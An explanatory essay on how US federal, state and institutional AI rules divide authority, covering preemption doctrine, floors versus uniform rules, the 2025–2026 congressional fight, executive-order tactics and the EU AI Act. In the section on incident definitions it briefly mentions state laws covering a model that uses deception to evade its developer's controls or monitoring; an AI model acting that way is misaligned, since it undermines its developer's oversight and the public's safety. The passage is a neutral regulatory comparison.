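# Minimum Standards or Uniform Rules: How National, State and Institutional AI Rules Should Divide Authority

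## Who makes AI rules, and how one level can override another

In the United States, Congress, federal agencies, state legislatures and the organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) all write rules for it. These rules often cover the same conduct. For a single model, a developer may be subject to a state statute, a federal testing agreement and its own safety policy. American law resolves most conflicts between the federal government and the states through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Members of Congress have fought since 2025 over whether to preempt state AI laws, and as of early December 2026 they have not decided.

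Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, impose one rule that no state may exceed, or divide the subject so that the federal government handles some matters and the states handle others. The European Union faces the same choice in dividing authority with its member states, and European lawyers call the first two arrangements "minimum" and "maximum" harmonisation.

### National, state and institutional rules

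Much of what the federal government does about frontier models, the most capable AI models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Access to models before release is also voluntary under the executive order that the White House issued in June 2026.

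States have gone further and passed statutes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines for violations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and together the three make up the state frontier laws. Most other state AI laws deal with particular uses of the technology. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which counted 107 laws directly about AI passed by forty-one states in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

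Institutions write the remaining rules. A hospital, for example, decides which diagnostic software its doctors may use. An AI company writes a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twenty leading companies signed commitments of this kind in Seoul in May 2024. An institution's rule ranks below any statute, so a company can hold itself to more than the law requires but cannot exempt itself from a legal duty.

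In practice, rules at different levels draw on one another. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a framework that the developer itself writes.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. Congress's intent determines how far a particular federal statute overrides state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the cases by how Congress showed that intent.

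In express preemption, Congress explicitly overrides state law in the text of a statute. For example, when Congress loosened federal control of airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services".

Courts can infer field preemption without such a clause. According to a short Duke University guide (2022), they do so when federal legislation is so complete that it leaves states nothing to supplement, or when the federal interest is overly dominant. Airspace is the standard example. Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft that flew under separate rules. The result was "a uniform and exclusive system of federal [airspace] regulation", a description quoted by Fu and Phillips-Robins.

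Conflict preemption has two forms. Impossibility preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. It would apply if a federal law required a company to keep an AI system's logs for twelve months and a state law required it to delete them after six. Obstacle preemption applies when a company could comply with both laws but the state law would undermine the federal goal. The Supreme Court applied it in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where a woman hurt in a 1987 Honda sued because the car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and the Court held, five to four, that a duty to install airbags would frustrate that choice. So a federal standard that looks like a minimum can block stricter state law if judges conclude that the regulator meant to leave companies options.

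Courts generally start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas that states have traditionally governed. But in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court refused to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause.

For frontier AI, express preemption is currently the most important kind. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models, so state laws have little federal law to conflict with and do not intrude on a field that federal law already occupies. An executive order cannot preempt state law without statutory authority, so the December 2025 order on state AI laws relied on lawsuits and conditions for federal funding.

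### What a preemption clause can do

A minimum standard, or floor, is a federal rule that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. A ceiling displaces stricter state rules. A uniform rule is both a floor and a ceiling, so every state has the same rule. Congress chose a uniform rule for labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after Vermont's labeling law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labeling requirements and set a much weaker federal standard. Congress can still let states enforce a uniform rule. Its earlier law on nutrition labels let states enforce the national standard but not change it.

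A moratorium bans state rules and puts no federal rule in their place. Nash (2010), in *Null Preemption*, analyzes the general case, in which the federal government sets a "zero level" of regulation and stops the states from adopting their own rules. Nash accepts that no regulation may sometimes be the right policy, but objects to one government making that decision for all the others. Nash would allow it only rarely, for instance where a state's rule would impose large costs on other states and the costs of a national rule would exceed its benefits.

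A moratorium has little precedent, since Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with a substantive federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. A moratorium would therefore need careful drafting, and opponents could cite the holding to challenge it in court.

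Congress can soften any of these clauses by adding a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a statute leaves in force. Duke University notes that the effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its exact wording, and even a well-worded one may not be enough. The statute in the airbag case had a savings clause for ordinary injury suits, but the suit still failed.

A waiver gives a state permission to depart from the federal rule. The best-known example is section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which forbids states to set emission standards for new vehicles but allows California to seek an exemption. The federal government must grant it unless California's determination is arbitrary, the state has no compelling and extraordinary need for its own standard, or the standard is inconsistent with the federal provisions. A state that relies on a waiver therefore depends on the agency that grants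 it. In the 2000s the Environmental Protection Agency argued that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, lost in the Supreme Court, and then refused California a waiver to regulate them. For a time neither government had a rule in force, which is Nash's main example of null preemption.

A sunset is a date on which a provision lapses unless Congress renews it. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so the state law can generally come back into force when the preemption clause lapses.

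### A simple model, and where it stops working

Many of these arrangements can be written as simple formulas when the rules differ only in stringency, meaning how much a rule demands on a single scale. Let *f* be the stringency of the federal rule and *s* that of a state's rule. Under a floor, a company in that state must meet the stricter of the two, max(*f*, *s*). Under a uniform rule, it must meet *f*, regardless of *s*. Under a moratorium, it has no requirement to meet.

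An invented example shows the differences. Suppose that Congress requires companies to keep records of an AI system's activity for 12 months. State A requires 6 months, State B has no rule and State C requires 36 months. Companies then have to keep records for the following number of months:

| Arrangement | State A | State B | State C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State rules only | 6 | 0 | 36 | 14 |
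| Federal floor of 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 20 |
| Uniform rule of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In States A and B, the floor and the uniform rule have the same effect. They differ only in State C, where the uniform rule cuts required retention by 24 months. The uniform rule raises the requirement in two of the three states but lowers the average from 14 months to 12. If Congress had chosen 36 months, the floor and the uniform rule would have the same effect in all three states, at least until some state wanted to require more. So the choice between them matters most when the federal rule is weak compared with the strictest state's, and arguments about preemption are often really about how high *f* should be.

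The table shows legal duties, but what companies actually do may differ. A company that cannot separate its records by state will keep all of them for 36 months under the floor, so State C's legislature in effect sets the national retention period. A stricter rule is also not necessarily better, because long retention helps investigators reconstruct accidents but leaves more user data in storage where someone can steal it.

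The model also applies to deadlines, where a shorter period is stricter. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident is stricter than California's 15-day one, so under a floor the shorter deadline prevails.

The model does not work for the form of a rule, meaning its definitions, its templates and the office that receives a report. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by a data policy think tank, compares how the state frontier laws and the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, define "critical safety incident". The draft's definition is broader in that it does not require actual harm, but it omits cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. A developer could therefore have to report a near miss that hurts nobody only to the federal government, and a model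 that deceives it only to California.

Neither definition is stricter than the other, so max(*f*, *s*) has no value. The two definitions overlap, and one would be stricter only if it contained all of the other. A company could obey both by reporting everything that falls under either, but that combined list would be a third definition that no legislature had voted for. Templates are a worse problem. If a federal form and a state form require different facts in a different order, filling in one does not help complete the other, so a developer facing *n* incompatible forms must fill in all *n*. With retention periods, a developer can comply with every rule by keeping one set of records for the longest period.

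A clause that preserves "more stringent" state laws leaves judges to decide whether a different definition is a stricter one. Congress can avoid this problem by treating the parts of a rule separately. For example, it could adopt a single federal definition of an incident and let states set shorter deadlines.

### What states may do when Congress is silent

If Congress enacts nothing (the first row of the table), states can regulate AI without federal permission, because they have a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents.

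The main limit comes from the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have interpreted this clause as also restricting the states, even where Congress has not acted, and this implied restriction is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states, but they usually uphold one that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

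In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in small pens, wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, and producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the idea that the Constitution almost automatically forbids state laws with such effects outside the state. The Court also rejected, by five votes to four, the producers' claim that the law placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce, but six justices kept the test that weighs such burdens against a law's benefits.

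State AI laws are fairly secure after *Ross*. SB 53 applies to a developer in Seattle on the same terms as one in San Francisco, and the objection that California is regulating work done in another state is no longer enough by itself to defeat the law. A challenger could still try to prove that the law's burdens clearly outweigh its benefits, but such claims seldom succeed. Companies that want relief from differing state laws are more likely to get it from Congress than from the courts.

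### The dispute in Congress since July 2025

Supporters of preemption failed badly in their first large attempt to block state AI laws. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates opposition to preemption in general, because the ban came with no federal rule to replace the state laws. Many senators who opposed it could support preemption as part of a law that regulates developers.

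No such law has passed. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. But *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do.

The November 2026 elections changed who will set the agenda, but neither party can legislate alone. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). They would need 60 votes to end a filibuster and a two-thirds majority to override a veto. A veto is a real possibility because the administration wants light regulation, as Londono (2026) stresses in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Any federal rule, and any preemption attached to it, will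 probably need votes from both parties.

The main events so far are these:

- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- March 2026: The White House publishes recommendations for a national AI law that would preempt state laws.
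- By early June 2026: The Illinois legislature passes SB 315.
- June 4, 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
- September 15, 2026: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
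- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both the House and the Senate.
- November 19, 2026: Senator John Hickenlooper asks the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation.
- November 23, 2026: Chris Van Hollen, one of those candidates, backs mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, as reported by Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.
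- December 2026: Three representatives launch a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety while bills wait in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

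## The case for one national rule

President Trump wants "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", a phrase that appears in the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. Large AI companies have made similar requests. In 2025 OpenAI sought "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states and offered to share data voluntarily with the federal government in return, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. Most of the arguments come from free-market analysts. Writing for the Cato Institute in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, Huddleston (2025) wrote that a federal privacy law should be "a ceiling not a floor", and made a similar case for AI.

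Supporters of one national rule argue that developers build each model once for a national market, that large states' rules burden people who cannot vote in those states, that differing rules hurt small companies most, and that the relevant expertise is in Washington.

### One model for a national market

An AI developer pays for research, chips and data centers before it has any customers, but serves each additional user at comparatively low cost. It usually sells the same model in every state, often as the basis for several products. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore see model development as a national market with large economies of scale. They draw on a strand of economics which holds that the most local government able to manage an issue should regulate it, provided that government bears the full effects of its own policies. In a market with large economies of scale, the cost of meeting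 conflicting rules can exceed the benefit of local choice.

Suppose one state required developers to remove certain data from training and another required them to keep it. A developer would have to train two models or leave one of the states. A rule about how people use a model is much less of a problem, because a company can change a product's settings in one state without changing the model.

Critics reply that companies can now tailor their products by state. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* contrasts two court decisions. In the early years of the web, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult content because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires some pornography sites to verify users' ages, and acknowledged how much the internet had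 changed. Websites can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state, and AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' privacy laws.

The reply works well for rules on what a chatbot tells its users, but less well for rules on training and testing, which take place before anyone in any state uses the model. It also fails for open models, which anyone can download. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that a developer who forbids the use of such a model in New York could still face liability there, because users can easily get around the ban. Perault and Ramaswamy write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and has a financial interest in the outcome.

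But few state laws would force a developer to change the model itself. When Fu and Phillips-Robins surveyed the states in September 2025, only Colorado had enacted extensive requirements for AI development. The state frontier laws passed since then mostly require documents and reports. A developer can write one safety framework that covers all three states. This takes some legal work, but it doesn't require training a second model.

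### Costs that cross state lines

A company that cannot tailor its product by state and cannot afford to leave California has to follow California's rule everywhere. Texans are then affected by a rule made by legislators they cannot vote out. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* warns that California could gain "de facto power" to regulate AI for the whole country. The Cato Institute adds that a company might withdraw a product from the entire United States to avoid breaking one state's law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, responds to the idea that states are laboratories for policy by saying, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment" (quoted in Nicastro 2025, *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*).

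A state legislature might pass a rule that benefits its own residents but is bad for the country. California has about 12 percent of the US population. Suppose a California rule costs AI users $100 million a year nationwide, spread evenly across the population, and brings $30 million a year in benefits, all to Californians. Californians pay $12 million and come out $18 million ahead. The rest of the country pays $88 million and gets nothing, so the country as a whole loses $70 million.

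The conclusion depends on who gets the benefits. Suppose instead that the rule prevents $150 million of damage a year, also spread evenly across the country. Californians gain $18 million and pay $12 million, while the country has a net gain of $50 million. A legislature that thought only of Californians would then make the right decision for everyone.

Rules against catastrophic accidents are closer to the second case, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease would also harm people in other states. California is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it probably bears more than 12 percent of the cost to developers. If anything, that gives its legislators a reason to be too lenient. The spillover argument is therefore stronger against a rule that serves a local preference than against SB 53.

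### The burden on small companies

Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, because a company must read the law, hire lawyers and set up procedures whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. If ten state laws each cost $50,000 a year to follow, the total is $500,000. That is a quarter of revenue for a startup with $2 million in annual revenue, and a negligible share for a company with $100 billion. Perault and Ramaswamy add that many startups have no general counsel or head of policy and cannot easily pass the cost on to customers.

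The argument is weak against the state frontier laws. SB 53, for example, requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which covers companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Evidence on the size of the burden is limited, and Huddleston's figures come from state privacy laws.

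A national rule could also be expensive for startups. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics say the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both provide uniformity, have slowed innovation more than safety required. A single regulator can delay every new product. Huddleston shares this concern and wants Congress to give agencies narrow powers over particular harms, as it did in the law on children's online privacy.

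### Expertise and national security

The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Most states could not do the same. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect a similar gap between federal and state capacity in AI, at least for the most extreme risks. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires specialists and possibly classified information that state officials do not normally see. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has agreements to test leading models before release.

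The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out its March recommendations to Congress, takes the argument further. It calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications" and concludes that states should not regulate it at all. That conclusion does not follow, because the national security implications are a good reason for Congress to act but do not show that a state law requiring a company to publish its safety plan does any harm.

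The same document recommends that Congress not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. The argument from expertise supports a federal rule backed by a capable regulator much more strongly than it supports removing state rules while federal experts depend on companies' cooperation.

### What Congress did with earlier technologies

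Past preemption laws offer some support for a national AI rule, though not for every version of it. Aviation is the clearest precedent. An aircraft can cross several states in one flight, and separate flight rules had already led to deaths by 1958. Differing state AI laws have so far produced paperwork and uncertainty. These burdens matter, but they are a weaker reason to exclude the states completely.

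Nutrition labels are a closer match. In the late 1980s many states were considering labeling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. The administration of George H. W. Bush was skeptical, and state officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress won the administration over by writing tough rules and letting states enforce them, and manufacturers accepted those rules to get uniformity.

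Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food shows when Congress will act against a single state. No other state had such a law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Experts also broadly agreed that the foods posed no additional risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that preempting an outlier state makes sense when its rule is both flawed and likely to become the national standard. In their view, Colorado's AI law was arguably flawed, but other states were not copying it in 2025.

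Three large states, by contrast, have adopted frontier laws. These laws could well become a national standard, but their requirements are modest and resemble what leading companies already do. They are therefore more like the labeling bills of the 1980s, where Congress adopted a strong version of the states' idea, than like Vermont's law. The timing also favors preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that preemption is most likely after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. The frontier laws are all recent, and they already differ in deadlines and definitions.

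Congress has rarely preempted state laws without replacing them, and *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) limits its power to do so. A 1992 federal statute barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey legalized it anyway, and the Supreme Court struck down the statute. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell a state legislature which laws to pass or not to pass.

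*Murphy* leaves Congress room to preempt state laws in order to deregulate. The Court approved of the 1978 airline clause, although it is worded as a ban on state laws, because it in effect gave airlines a federal right to set fares and routes without state interference. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the same statute greatly reduced federal regulation of fares and routes, so Congress has preempted states before in order to deregulate. But that clause covered a few aspects of one industry, while the 2025 moratorium covered AI in every industry that uses it.

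### Uniformity without a statute

After the moratorium failed, the administration tried to restrain the states by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and directs agencies to act against "onerous" state laws until Congress adopts one. It uses several tools:

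- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs".
- States with laws on that list lose access to part of a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or that agree in writing not to enforce it while they receive the money.
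- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

All of these tools depend on powers that Congress has already granted. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the Justice Department cannot create preemption by suing, and that courts do not treat variety among state laws as a constitutional injury. Congress must authorize any conditions on federal money, and the conditions must be clear and related to the program's purpose. A state's rules on AI hiring tools seem to have little to do with laying broadband cable. The two commissions could preempt state law only within their own statutes, which Congress did not write with AI models in mind.

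The order may still discourage states from legislating. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) describes a Utah bill that would have imposed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. The bill won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry groups opposed it. The paper also describes an Arizona proposal on labeling synthetic media that lost momentum after the order. Neither case proves much, because ordinary lobbying might have stopped the Utah bill, and Ko and Stroud took part in the early Arizona discussions.

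New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month the order was issued, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 the following spring. Utah and Arizona have Republican legislatures, which are presumably more receptive to a Republican White House. If the order mainly deters states like Utah and Arizona, it leaves in place the laws its supporters most want to remove, those in California, New York and Illinois, and the country is no closer to one national rule.

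Colorado's SB 24-205 requires developers and users of AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court on April 9, 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that the government had never before directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

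The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado's law violates the Equal Protection Clause. It says that the law pushes companies to treat people differently by race and sex to avoid unintended disparities, and that it exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity. A win on those grounds would not establish that states must leave AI to the federal government, and it would not help a company that objects to SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination.

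The case had practical effects before any final ruling. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the federal court paused enforcement. It also describes a compromise bill in Colorado that drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moves the effective date to January 2027. Lawsuits can weaken state laws one at a time, but they cannot create a national rule. The Cato Institute, which favors preemption, prefers a statute partly because a later president could quickly revoke the order.

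### The "undue burden" test

The administration's March 2026 framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, penalize developers for what other people do with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be legal without it. They would keep their zoning laws, their control over how state agencies use AI, and "laws of general applicability", such as laws against fraud.

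In *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, published in Just Security, the legal scholar David Rubenstein objects that "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption law. The phrase comes from cases on the dormant Commerce Clause, where judges weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The framework mentions burdens on AI but not benefits. If a state's logging rule cost companies $10 million a year and prevented $50 million of fraud, a judge who weighed costs against benefits would almost certainly uphold it, but one who looked only at the burden might not.

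The exception for general laws is also unclear. Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. Such a rule applies an old, general ban on discrimination, but through a statute about software, and the framework does not settle which fact determines whether the exception applies. Rubenstein finds the line between developing and deploying a model just as uncertain. A state might require a bias audit of training data before a model's release to consumers, and a court could treat that rule as regulating either development or deployment.

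Rubenstein's objection is especially damaging because the main benefit of a national rule is supposed to be certainty. Under an undue burden test, a company could not know which state laws still applied to it until courts had ruled on each one, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree. Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by listing the subjects that states may not regulate, as it did for airlines, and by setting the federal duties that replace state law.

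### A strict uniform rule

A uniform rule can be stricter than the state laws it replaces. In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

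SB 53 gives no California official the power to stop a release. On that point, the Senate bill would raise the standard in every state, including California. The bill could still remove protections if it preempted state laws on subjects it did not regulate, such as chatbots for children. It would also depend on a single enforcer, the commerce secretary. If the secretary never asked for proof, no state could impose its own rule.

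The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had concerns about the bill. By late September the talks had stalled, and the committee could not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell then released her own plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats won the Senate in November, and committee chairs come from the majority party, so Cantwell could replace Cruz as chair in January. She would then have a large say over any bill that preempts the states.

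### The European Union's uniform rule

The European Union already has a largely uniform AI law. The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without national legislation. The EU adopted it mainly under its power to create a single market. On the subjects that the Act covers, a member state may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. France, for example, could not demand a separate safety certificate for a medical AI system that already meets the Act's requirements. When Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, it included a clause that the law creates no obligations beyond those in the Act for AI systems and general-purpose models.

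Uniform rules can have more than one enforcer. National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act, while the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Act sets uniform rules on most matters but allows stricter national rules on some. Member states may keep or adopt laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, or allow collective agreements that do so. A country could, for instance, give employees the right to refuse automated scheduling. Member states may also restrict facial recognition in public places more tightly than the Act does.

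The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, shows how changing a uniform rule affects everyone it covers. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to apply from August 2026. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for showing compliance, and the amendments postponed these duties to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

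A single amendment gave companies the same new dates in every EU member state, whereas Colorado's decisions to delay its AI law changed nothing for companies elsewhere in the United States. But the EU delay also applied in countries that might have preferred to keep the original date. A member state that wanted the duties on credit scoring to begin in August 2026 could not impose them on its own, although it could still act on AI in the workplace under the exception for workers' rights.

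## The case for a national minimum that states may exceed

Under a minimum standard, a member state that disliked the EU's delay could have kept the August 2026 date for its own residents. Supporters of a federal minimum expect the federal government to make mistakes about AI, and they want American states to have the same freedom to act when it does.

### Why a floor and a ceiling are not mirror images

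Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that federal floors and ceilings differ in who can act after Congress sets them. If Congress sets a floor, state legislatures and agencies can still require more, and courts can still hear injury suits. A ceiling makes the federal standard final until the federal government changes it. Buzbee calls this a "unitary federal choice", which in practice means a uniform rule.

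Buzbee cares about this because regulators often get things wrong. Companies usually know more about their products than officials do. An industry can also gain enough influence over an agency to make it serve the industry's interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. Agencies and legislatures are slow, and may keep a standard long after the facts behind it have changed. Under a uniform rule, only the federal government can correct such errors, and a captured agency has little reason to do so.

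Suppose Congress requires developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and bars states from requiring other tests. Two years later, researchers discover a new danger. No developer has to test for it until federal officials act. If the federal rule were only a minimum, one state could require the test, and Congress could then adopt the requirement or learn from that state's experience that the test was useless.

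States can deal with a regional danger that federal officials treat as a low priority. Verchick and Mendelson (2009), in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism*, give the example of lead in imported Mexican candy. Florida, California, Texas and Arizona were acting against it by 1994, but the Food and Drug Administration did not issue guidance to the industry until October 2006. AI also changes quickly, so a ten-year ban on state rules would have covered technology that nobody voting on the ban could foresee. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the liberal Center for American Progress, points out that large language models did not exist ten years earlier.

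Lawsuits can also correct a regulator's mistake. A person who sues a company can usually demand its internal documents and question its engineers under oath, so a court may learn things the agency never asked about. Verchick and Mendelson add that the prospect of such suits pushes manufacturers to fix dangers regulators have not yet anticipated. A national minimum normally leaves these suits available, although the airbag case shows that Congress needs to say so clearly.

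Advocates of free markets reply that a uniform rule is meant to be final so that manufacturers can plan. Buzbee's argument also has a gap, because a floor lets states correct a federal rule that is too weak but not one that is too strict. If Congress required an expensive test that turned out to be worthless, no state could excuse its own companies from it.

States can also add mistakes. Suppose the federal rule is too weak, and each of the 50 states independently has a 2 percent chance of fixing the problem in a given year. The chance that at least one state does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. But if the federal rule is already right, and each state independently has a 2 percent chance of adding a harmful requirement that year, the chance that at least one does so is also about 64 percent.

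The choice therefore depends on which kind of mistake is worse and which is harder to undo. A state can repeal a bad reporting rule, or Congress can preempt it, with some wasted money and delay, but no legislature can reverse an epidemic that a poorly tested model helped to start. Buzbee's argument is strongest for risks of that kind and weaker for everyday products, where strict rules can keep useful tools from people and weak ones do limited damage. Buzbee (2008), in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*, accepts that ceilings are sometimes appropriate.

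### Why have a federal floor at all

Even if states can correct mistakes, the traditional objection to Congress leaving AI to them is that they may "race to the bottom". One state loosens its rules to attract a factory, a neighbor loosens its own to keep up, and both end up with less protection than their residents want. A national minimum limits how far states can loosen their rules.

Scholars disagree about how often states loosen standards too far to attract business. Richard Revesz argued that states have good reason to choose the standards that are best for their residents overall, counting both jobs and clean air. Kirsten Engel replied that politicians will loosen standards too far because they want voters to see them doing everything possible to win new business. Verchick and Mendelson side with Engel.

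A race to the bottom is probably less of a danger for frontier AI than for factories. A factory that leaves California no longer has to meet the state's smokestack limits, but an AI developer that moves to Texas must still obey SB 53 if it continues to serve Californians. A governor might still weaken an AI bill to look friendly to the industry, which is the behavior Engel describes, but the state would gain little from it.

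Free riding is a better reason for a federal floor on catastrophic risks. Illinois has about 4 percent of the US population. If it spent $10 million a year on inspectors, and this prevented $100 million a year in damage spread evenly across the country, its residents would gain only $4 million of that benefit. The state would lose $6 million, while the country as a whole would gain $90 million. Every state has the same incentive to wait for another to pay. A federal floor solves this by making everyone contribute.

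A floor also guarantees every American some protection, wherever they live. This matters more for local uses of AI than for frontier models, since a developer that follows a safety framework to comply with California law will generally follow it everywhere. Alvarez notes that New Hampshire and Oregon bar police from using real-time facial recognition and similar tools in public without a warrant. A federal floor could extend that protection to every other state.

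### Disagreement about what AI law is for

Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), gives a different reason for overlapping authority. A single national policy requires agreement on its goals, and Americans do not agree. President Biden's 2023 executive order put safety, equity and civil rights first. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and within days ordered agencies to prioritize American dominance in AI. If the federal government alone made AI policy, the whole country's policy would have changed direction that week.

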